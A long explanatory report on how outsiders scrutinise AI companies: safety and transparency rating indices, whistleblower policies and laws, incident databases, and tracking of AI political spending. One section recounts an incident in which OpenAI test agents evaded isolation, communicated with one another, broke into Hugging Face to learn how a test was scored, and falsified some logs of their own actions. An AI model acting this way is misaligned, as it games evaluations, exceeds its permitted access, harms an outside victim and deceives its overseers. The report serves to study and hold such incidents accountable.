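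The lower half of the ranking is much less stable. If current harms were left out, xAI would probably rise from seventh to fifth, scoring 0.54 against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai. If current harms counted four times as much as each of the other domains, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai would both overtake Meta. So the index is a fairly good basis for saying that Anthropic did better than Google DeepMind on this evidence, but a poor one for saying that Z.ai did better than xAI.

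### How far to trust the reviewers

The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, and it applied the same search rules to every company. The published report includes the evidence the reviewers saw. The reviewers also got background on Chinese regulation, so that they wouldn't mark Chinese companies down merely for lacking the voluntary policies common in the United States.

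The institute also acknowledges that its staff can't verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are true. For example, Anthropic said in its survey response that most of the safeguards in its safety framework were fully in place, and the reviewers had to take its word for it. The institute concedes that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. It left out the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

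Two of the seven reviewers lead advocacy groups. Sneha Revanur is president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. On the Future of Life Institute's website, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Neither has an obvious financial conflict, but one indicator is how a company behaves towards AI safety laws. A reviewer who campaigns for such laws may therefore be grading companies that lobbied against them.

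Harsh reviewers probably have little effect on the ranking. Suppose all seven reviewers grade a domain and two of them mark every company a full letter lower than the others do. Each company's score would fall by 2/7 of a point, or about 0.29, which is roughly the difference between a C+ and a C. The order wouldn't change, because the two were equally harsh on everyone. Harsh reviewers are therefore a better reason to doubt the letter grades than the ranking. Reviewers who were harsh on only some companies would distort the ranking more, but this is impossible to check because the grades are confidential.

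Two of the indicators are harder to defend. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute organised that statement but doesn't say so in its description of the indicator. The other is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both are among the ten information-sharing indicators. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A on both would raise a company's score in that domain by 0.8 and its overall score by about 0.13.

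That is too little to affect the top four places, but cooperating with the institute may well have decided fifth. Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The institute could easily fix this by reporting survey responses and signatures without counting them towards a grade.

Answering the survey may also affect how well a company ranks. The five companies that answered it took the top five places, and xAI's fall came in the first edition for which it sent no answers. Careless companies are probably less likely to reply, and the answers probably also give reviewers more to reward.

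According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told AFP that the grading framework doesn't suit the way it develops models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey. Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators. For example, it is very hard for a company to stop customers from training the safeguards out of a model that anyone can download. But Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, which a company can write whether or not its models are open.

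### Scoring disclosure alone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids most of these judgements by scoring only what companies disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much data it trained its model on, who tested the model for risks, and how many people use it. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

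Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 89% of them, compared with 76% agreement for the White House commitments. Most of the improvement probably comes from giving each indicator a sample answer and notes on what would satisfy it.

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The index measures how much companies disclose rather than how safe their models are, so a company could get full marks for openly describing a dangerous model. Disclosure is still worth measuring separately because other watchdogs depend on it.

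### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition had a different list of companies and mostly different questions, so the drop is not clear evidence of a collapse in transparency, although Wan and colleagues do say that progress has deteriorated.

Much of the 17-point fall in the average score comes from changes in which companies were rated. Nine of the 13 companies were also in the 2024 edition, and their scores average 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average about 22, which lowers the overall average by about eight points. Score changes were published for eight of the returning companies, ranging from a gain of 31 for IBM to losses of 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. The average change was a loss of 5.75 points, so only about a third of the fall happened at companies rated in both years. The remaining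 three points or so reflect the absence of companies that scored relatively well in 2024.

Even that third is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by saying that its model generated text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

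Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral's case is more ambiguous, because part of the fall in its score came from replacing a model that anyone could download in 2024 with one that was not downloadable in 2025. The evidence supports a real decline in transparency at several large companies, but not an industry-wide decline close to 17 points.

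### What cooperation does to a score

Companies can raise their scores considerably by taking part. The seven that prepared their own reports for the 2025 edition average 54, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote average 25. A company that prepares its own report can reveal things no outsider could have found, such as how it organises the staff who build its models.

Some of the gap between companies that prepared reports and those that didn't would exist anyway, because open companies are more willing to write reports. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log, where preparing a report shouldn't help. Companies that had prepared reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group therefore scored about 30% higher on these indicators but more than twice as high overall,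 which suggests that preparing a report accounts for much of the overall gap.

Companies could also respond to their first scores. They clarified or corrected an average of about 19 indicators, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points. These responses make the results more accurate and get more information published, but a company can also score low because its policy team was too busy to take part. One company gave that reason for not participating. Fourteen companies prepared reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, which probably also lowered the 2025 average.

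### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's assessment is much narrower. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues rated only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks. They excluded system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish far more of these than small ones.

The 65 criteria come from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. One is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept from each kind of danger, for example as a number of deaths. A company's framework scores from 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention to 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

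Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are very low, but SaferAI is comparing a young industry with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score any of the twelve had earned on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. This is probably the most useful figure in the study, because a company can't easily call a practice unrealistic when a competitor has already committed to it.

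The researchers caution that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well by setting clear danger thresholds that were far too high. It could also break its commitments without losing marks. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The score may still be right, since a framework written with SaferAI's help should do well on SaferAI's criteria. Unlike the AI Safety Index's reviewers, Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a sceptic can check G42's line by line.

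SaferAI has revised its ratings several times. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the July 2025 edition, and SaferAI updated the ratings again in July 2026. The scores above are for the 2025 frameworks, so Anthropic's 34% applies to the policy it had before it dropped its promise to pause.

### Where the three raters agree

Five companies appear in all three sets of ratings.

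| Company | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

All three rankings put Anthropic first and xAI last, but they order the companies in between differently, mostly because they measure different things. Google beats OpenAI on disclosure. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because, according to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework commits it to more specific work on how disasters could happen and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. The AI Safety Index also counts research and testing, where Google is much stronger. When its reviewers looked only at safety frameworks, they gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-,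 a far smaller gap than the one between the companies' overall scores.

The raters disagree most about how good the leader is. Anthropic's framework got a B- from the AI Safety Index's reviewers, which most people would read as decent, and 34% from SaferAI, which most people would read as a fail. A company can quote whichever score it prefers, so its rank is more informative than its score unless the reader knows what the rater requires for full marks.

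The raters' agreement about first and last place is also weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. All three raters also rely mainly on what companies publish, so a careful company that published little would score badly with all of them, and Anthropic, which publishes a lot, would score well even if it were no more careful than its rivals.

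## Finding out what companies do not publish

To learn what company documents leave out, outsiders depend on insiders, court records, databases of incidents and, occasionally, an invitation to investigate.

### Insiders

Employees may know about a test their company ran but didn't publish, or a warning that managers overruled. An internal document can prove that a company knew of a risk on a particular date. One person's account is weaker evidence, because few employees see a whole decision and some have a grievance. A watchdog with such an account therefore needs a document or a second witness before it publishes.

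Companies have used contracts to discourage former employees from speaking out. In May 2024 it came out that people leaving OpenAI would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. According to The Information, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the rule. Meta enforced a contract clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her on stage in London in late 2025, sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

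Most insiders complain to their employer first, which exposes them to retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project founded in 2024, gives two SEC figures in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In 2021, 75% of people whose reports to the SEC succeeded had first raised the matter inside their company. People who had done so also accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two figures describe different groups. Treating them as one group would imply that people who went to their employer first suffer retaliation about six times as often as everyone else, but the true ratio could be quite different. A higher risk does make sense, since a company can't retaliate over a complaint it doesn't know about.

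### How support groups help

AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free and offers grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

Suppose an engineer at Larkspur, a fictional company, suspects that the company ran its published safety tests on a weaker model than the one it released. Before deciding whether to report this, she could first ask an expert, in general terms, whether such a difference would matter. If it would, a lawyer could check her contract for secrecy clauses and for terms that let Larkspur take back her shares, and tell her whom she can legally inform.

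AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer before reporting anything serious, even internally. A company's own lawyers often handle internal reports, and their duty is to the company. AIWI also says that a large share of the current and former staff it interviewed didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One person in its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. AIWI is campaigning on the issue and gives no percentages, so its evidence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

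### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out who can report a concern, to whom, and what protection they get. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign at an event on Capitol Hill, asking AI companies to publish theirs. Its launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, reported that five of the six companies targeted had not done so: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy in October 2024, after the row over its leaving agreements. The call had more than 35 signatories, including whistleblowing organisations, academics and former AI company employees.

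AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets and that firms in other industries, such as Heineken, already publish theirs. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. Executives reasonably worry that staff might release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. That worry bears on what a policy should allow, but it is hardly a reason to keep the policy secret.

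One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

Anthropic published a policy for staff reports in December 2025, but it covered only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic kept private. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the framework's promise to pause, which also narrowed what staff could report under the published policy.

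OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations and judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI still had no public policy when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The number of target companies with a published policy had risen from one to two in almost a year. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to even this increase. Both companies acted within about two weeks of 1 January, when SB 53 began to require large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel. The law doesn't require them to publish a policy, though, so the campaign may have influenced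 the decision to publish.

The EU's code of practice encourages companies to publish the policy but doesn't require it. It lists putting the policy on a company's website as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. Google, Mistral and xAI have all signed the chapter that contains this example.

### Published policies and good policies

AIWI's campaign rates only transparency. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy, even a terrible one, and Level 2 by publishing results, such as how many reports it received and how many of the people who made them later left.

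The Future of Life Institute tries to measure the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies. It scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the company's answers to the institute's survey. The first scores below come from its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Public policy by June 2026 | Quality, November 2025 | Quality, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
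| Anthropic | Yes, for its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | No | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | 0.5 |

Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI both times without publishing its policy. But its score rests largely on what it told the institute, which outsiders can't check. AIWI cites a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three.

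The small gaps between the top scores mean little. In July, the institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for letting anonymous reporters and investigators communicate, although OpenAI's hotline does this, according to its policy. Changing that 0 to a 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. It matters more that no company earned any points for measuring how well its system works.

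Publishing a policy at least lets outsiders find problems in it. AIWI praised OpenAI's new deadlines of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update. But in the policy that OpenAI (2026) published, those deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct. A safety concern counts as misconduct if someone broke the law or intentionally broke company policy. If an engineer thinks a model is dangerous but doesn't think anyone broke a rule, neither deadline applies to her report. OpenAI promises only to notify her when its review ends, and says the review isn't a formal investigation.

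### Legal protection

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report a breach of any law, either inside the company or to a government agency. SB 53 placed new legal duties on AI companies, so this protection now covers reports of more kinds of misconduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that large developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so an employee who reports such a statement is reporting a breach of the law.

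SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law. The staff who signed the 2024 open letter had worried that such reports were unprotected. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only "covered employees" have this protection. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes them as those involved in risk assessment, safety management or incident response. An engineer in another team who noticed the same danger would have a weaker claim. The employer must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel, which OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly promise. Illinois's new law contains very similar clauses.

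The penalties are small for companies of this size. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* notes that California's general law caps civil penalties at $10,000 per employee for each violation, while staff at these companies often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive is broader than California's laws. It covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. An employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press or a civil society group, for example if the authorities failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. California's two laws protect reports to the authorities or within the company, so an insider in San Francisco who sends documents to a civil society group takes a much greater legal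 risk than one in the EU.

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with some support from both parties. It had not become law when AIWI checked its status in January 2026. Until it does, employees outside states with their own AI laws have to fit their concerns into older rules, such as those on financial fraud. The Supreme Court has ruled that one of these, a major financial law called the Dodd-Frank Act, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer.

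### Court records

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and make its executives answer questions under oath. Testimony about OpenAI's board became public this way, as the tobacco industry's internal files had decades earlier. People who testify usually have better protection than someone who leaks, because the court has ordered them to speak. But a case can take years, judges can seal evidence, and the parties ask only about the issues in dispute.

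Court filings also record what a company says about itself. When xAI sued OpenAI, it told the court it was a Nevada benefit corporation, meaning a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit, and it was still saying so in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's index notes that xAI's change of status became public only later. The filings prove what xAI told the court, but not whether anyone meant to mislead it.

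### Incident databases

An incident database collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, and most reports link to a news story. Editors decide whether each report fits the database's definition of an incident and whether it describes a new event or one already listed. They don't normally investigate the event, so an entry is only as reliable as the reporting behind it.

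The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies mainly on software to scan news articles from around the world, pick out those that seem to describe harm or danger from AI, and group articles about the same event. The software covers far more news than volunteers could read, but it can misclassify a story or count one event twice.

Both databases are good for showing that a type of failure has happened and for finding earlier cases. They place no extra burden on the original source because the story is usually public already. For the same reason, they rarely reveal anything a company has kept secret.

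Incident databases don't show how often AI systems fail. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for Larkspur's chatbot, which had 400 million conversations, and 10 for a rival's, which had 20 million. Suppose also that the press reported half of Larkspur's incidents, because the company is famous, but only a tenth of the rival's. The real totals are then 80 and 100, or 0.2 incidents per million conversations for Larkspur and 5 for the rival. Larkspur has four times as many listed incidents, but its incident rate is 25 times lower. People outside the companies usually don't know the number of conversations, and nobody knows what share of incidents the press reports. A rising count may reflect more failures, more users or more journalists covering AI.

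### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much can depend on an outside victim. Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected activity by AI agents in a test; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
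| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Another alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
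| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model the agents used. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare evidence to find out. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and four since Hugging Face's announcement.

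When OpenAI (2026) first took responsibility, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was narrowly true, but the alert it referred to came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI's staff didn't connect the two until the next day. The August report conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

The takeover of OpenAI's internal system, discovered on 5 July, was also serious, but it had no outside victim to announce it. OpenAI privately told the maker of the affected software about the flaw the next day. The public heard about the earlier trouble only in August, after the Hugging Face attack had led to an investigation. If the agents had never left OpenAI's systems, the public might not know about any of it.

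OpenAI eventually disclosed a lot, including in a talk at a security conference and in the 37-page August report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report still left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Lawsuits and official inquiries may reveal more.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI also let in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

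The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation for the break-in. In July the company had said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make those answers look honestly earned. This is arguably more worrying, because it means the agents were trying to hide their cheating. Some had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators reviewed contained small falsifications. Anyone investigating a later incident will have to check whether the logs are accurate.

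The investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and read records of the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

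But OpenAI set the period the reviewers could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had handled its own investigation, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

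There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found it made mistakes and often described the agents too charitably. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have caught them.

METR also acknowledged that pressure affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. It needs good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators in, which a harsher report might have done.

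METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data to see how often similar incidents happened while a model was being trained, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's terms barred METR from investigating how the behaviour originated in training, and METR could not compel the company to allow it. California's attorney general, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, can seek information without the company's permission.

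## Tracking political and safety spending

Outsiders can follow AI companies' political money in detail because election law makes political committees report it. No comparable law makes a company report what it spends on safety. A voter can find out that a committee paid $72,894.51 for one batch of mail attacking a candidate, but not how much computing power OpenAI gives its alignment researchers.

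### Which money leaves a record

The most detailed public records come from super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC filings | Donors, payments, and which candidate each payment supports or opposes | The people behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit |
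| US lobbying reports, filed quarterly | Total spent on federal lobbying, with the bills and agencies involved | The cost of each issue, and usually which side the company took |
| EU transparency register, updated yearly | Lobbying costs within a range, staff numbers and topics | Exact sums; organisations declare their own figures |
| Charity tax returns, filed yearly | Income, spending, grants and top salaries | Most donors' names, and anything recent |
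| Securities filings | Company accounts, including the total cost of research | How much of the research concerned safety |

Dark money is political spending by organisations that need not name their donors. Dark money groups spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in the 2024 elections, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, and that total leaves out many kinds of online advertising. Both of the big AI spending networks of 2026 included a dark money nonprofit. OpenAI also funded a child-safety front group, and that funding would not have appeared in any election filing.

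FEC records also leave out most spending on state politics. Meta announced plans to put $65 million into two committees for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A tracker built only on federal filings would miss most of that money.

### How AI Money Watch works

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, launched AI Money Watch on 10 June 2026. The site tracks Leading the Future, a super PAC network founded in August 2025 that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. It uses public Federal Election Commission filings to show voters how much the network is spending and on whom, according to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026).

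The most useful filing for tracking political spending is a short form that a super PAC must submit within a day or two of spending a sizeable amount on a race. A typical example is the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic candidates, filed on 14 February. It lists seven payments, including three against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York: $113,611.11 and $11,111.11 for digital advertising, and $72,894.51 for mail. Each entry gives the payee, purpose, date and candidate, whether the payment supports or opposes the candidate, and a running total for the race.

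The form never mentions Leading the Future, so anyone using these forms to build a public tracker has to record separately that Think Big belongs to that group. The tracker must add up the individual payments and ignore the running totals. All three Bores entries carry the same running total of $1,217,293.68, and adding those would give $3.65 million. Committees also correct their filings, so the newest version has to replace the old one. A similar tracker run by the news site Transformer does this automatically and fetches new filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

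At its launch, AI Money Watch covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates, Common Dreams reported. The site showed that the network had spent $5.7 million against Bores and $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, and visitors could share the figures on social media. That evening, Think Big (2026) reported $357,785 of advertising for Joseph Morelle, a New York congressman. The running totals show no earlier spending on his race, so the site's list was probably out of date within hours.

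The site's bigger weakness is that it tracks only one side. A New Yorker who looked up Bores would have seen the money spent against him but not the larger sum that a rival network, Public First, was spending to elect him. Public First wants stronger regulation and is backed by Anthropic. The writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, shows the two networks side by side in Citation Needed's *Networks*. Demand Progress describes its site as tracking dark money, but the site shows only disclosed money. It can't show what Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, spends or who funds it. Demand Progress is the same kind of nonprofit and doesn't have to name its donors either.

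### From the donors to Alex Bores

Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. FEC filings show nearly every step in the funding of the campaign against him.

Leading the Future began with very few donors. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. In February 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave another $25 million.

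Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million on 15 December 2025. By mid-October 2026, it had supplied $24.5 million of the $25.03 million Think Big had raised, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, far more than on any other candidate.

Voters who saw the adverts would have learned little about AI. The Los Angeles Times describes adverts and mailings that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the US immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. One of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. The best argument for tracking the money is that the adverts did not indicate why their funders objected to Bores.

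Spending disclosures may not show who did the work. Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants by the time of Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the campaign-finance watchdog sent to the FEC in May. Lantern was set up on 30 October 2025, the same day as the company that received nearly all the spending of American Mission, the network's Republican arm. Both companies gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that they are shells that hide the firms doing the actual work, which would mean the public doesn't know who made the attack on Bores, even though it knows who paid for it.

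The filings also don't show that OpenAI paid for any of this. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs and that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. A tracker that groups donors by employer, as Transformer's does, can make a personal gift look like a corporate one. But readers may reasonably care that a company's president is funding a campaign against regulation while the company says it supports regulation.

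### Raised, pledged and spent

News reports throughout 2026 gave the size of Leading the Future as $125 million, but they used the figure for different things. In February the Los Angeles Times used it for the group's planned spending. NOTUS used it for what the whole network, including its nonprofits, said it had raised in the second half of 2025. By September Scripps News was describing it as money from the super PAC's donors.

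The super PAC's FEC filing for the end of 2025 shows $50.3 million. Its recorded total had risen to $75.1 million by November 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint gives a figure of "over $125 million," apparently because it counts some money twice. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, but the FEC filing lists the founders' 2025 gifts as their shares of the firm's gift. Without the repeated $50 million, the complaint's list also comes to $75.1 million.

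That leaves about $50 million of the network's own figure without a public record. Some of it probably went to Build American AI, and some may have been pledges. In April the network announced a higher figure, $140 million, which Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported as money raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls the same sum "committed". The difference matters because Brockman later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million.

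Transfers cause a similar problem. A dollar that moves from Leading the Future to Think Big appears as income in both committees' filings, so adding up every committee's income counts it twice. Even a careful tracker like Citation Needed may have made this mistake. Its total for the network rose from $75.8 million in July to $80.8 million in November, and the extra $5 million looks like one of these transfers.

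Public First's finances are harder to follow because its money comes mainly through Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Scripps News, which mistakenly calls the group a super PAC, reported in September that it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. In July, Citation Needed could find only $9.2 million raised by Public First's three super PACs, which had already spent $20.8 million. The two figures differ partly because super PACs report their spending within days but their income only monthly or quarterly.

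*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for the Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to Public First Action could not pay for election work. Outsiders have no good way to check whether the group complies. Even if it does, Anthropic's money can pay for its staff and issue campaigns, which frees other donors' money for elections.

The reported sums for spending differ mainly because they cover different things.

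| Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge, October 2026 |
| $37.3 million | Leading the Future's super PACs, 50 federal races | Citation Needed, November 2026 |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, all midterm spending | NDTV Profit, November 2026 |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit, November 2026 |

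The $37.3 million figure is the easiest to confirm. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*) and about $10 million on the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The higher figure of $54 million presumably includes spending that federal reports on candidates leave out, such as the more than $2 million the group spent on the Florida governor's race. Stan also gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats.

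The delay in reporting income can keep donors secret until after a vote. Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to the network, began running adverts in mid-October and spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. On 1 December, the latest accounts on Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) still ended at 30 September and showed no income, so voters could not look up who had paid for the adverts. The Intercept (2026) described "pop-up" super PACs that took advantage of reporting rules in the same way before the Illinois primaries.

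### What the election results can't show

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom ten (59%) won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A group that backed only safe incumbents could have a nearly perfect record without changing any result.

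The defeats are also hard to interpret. Graham lost despite $4.8 million from two of the network's super PACs, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes a strong national swing that carried Democrats to victory in places they rarely win, so she might have lost by more without the money.

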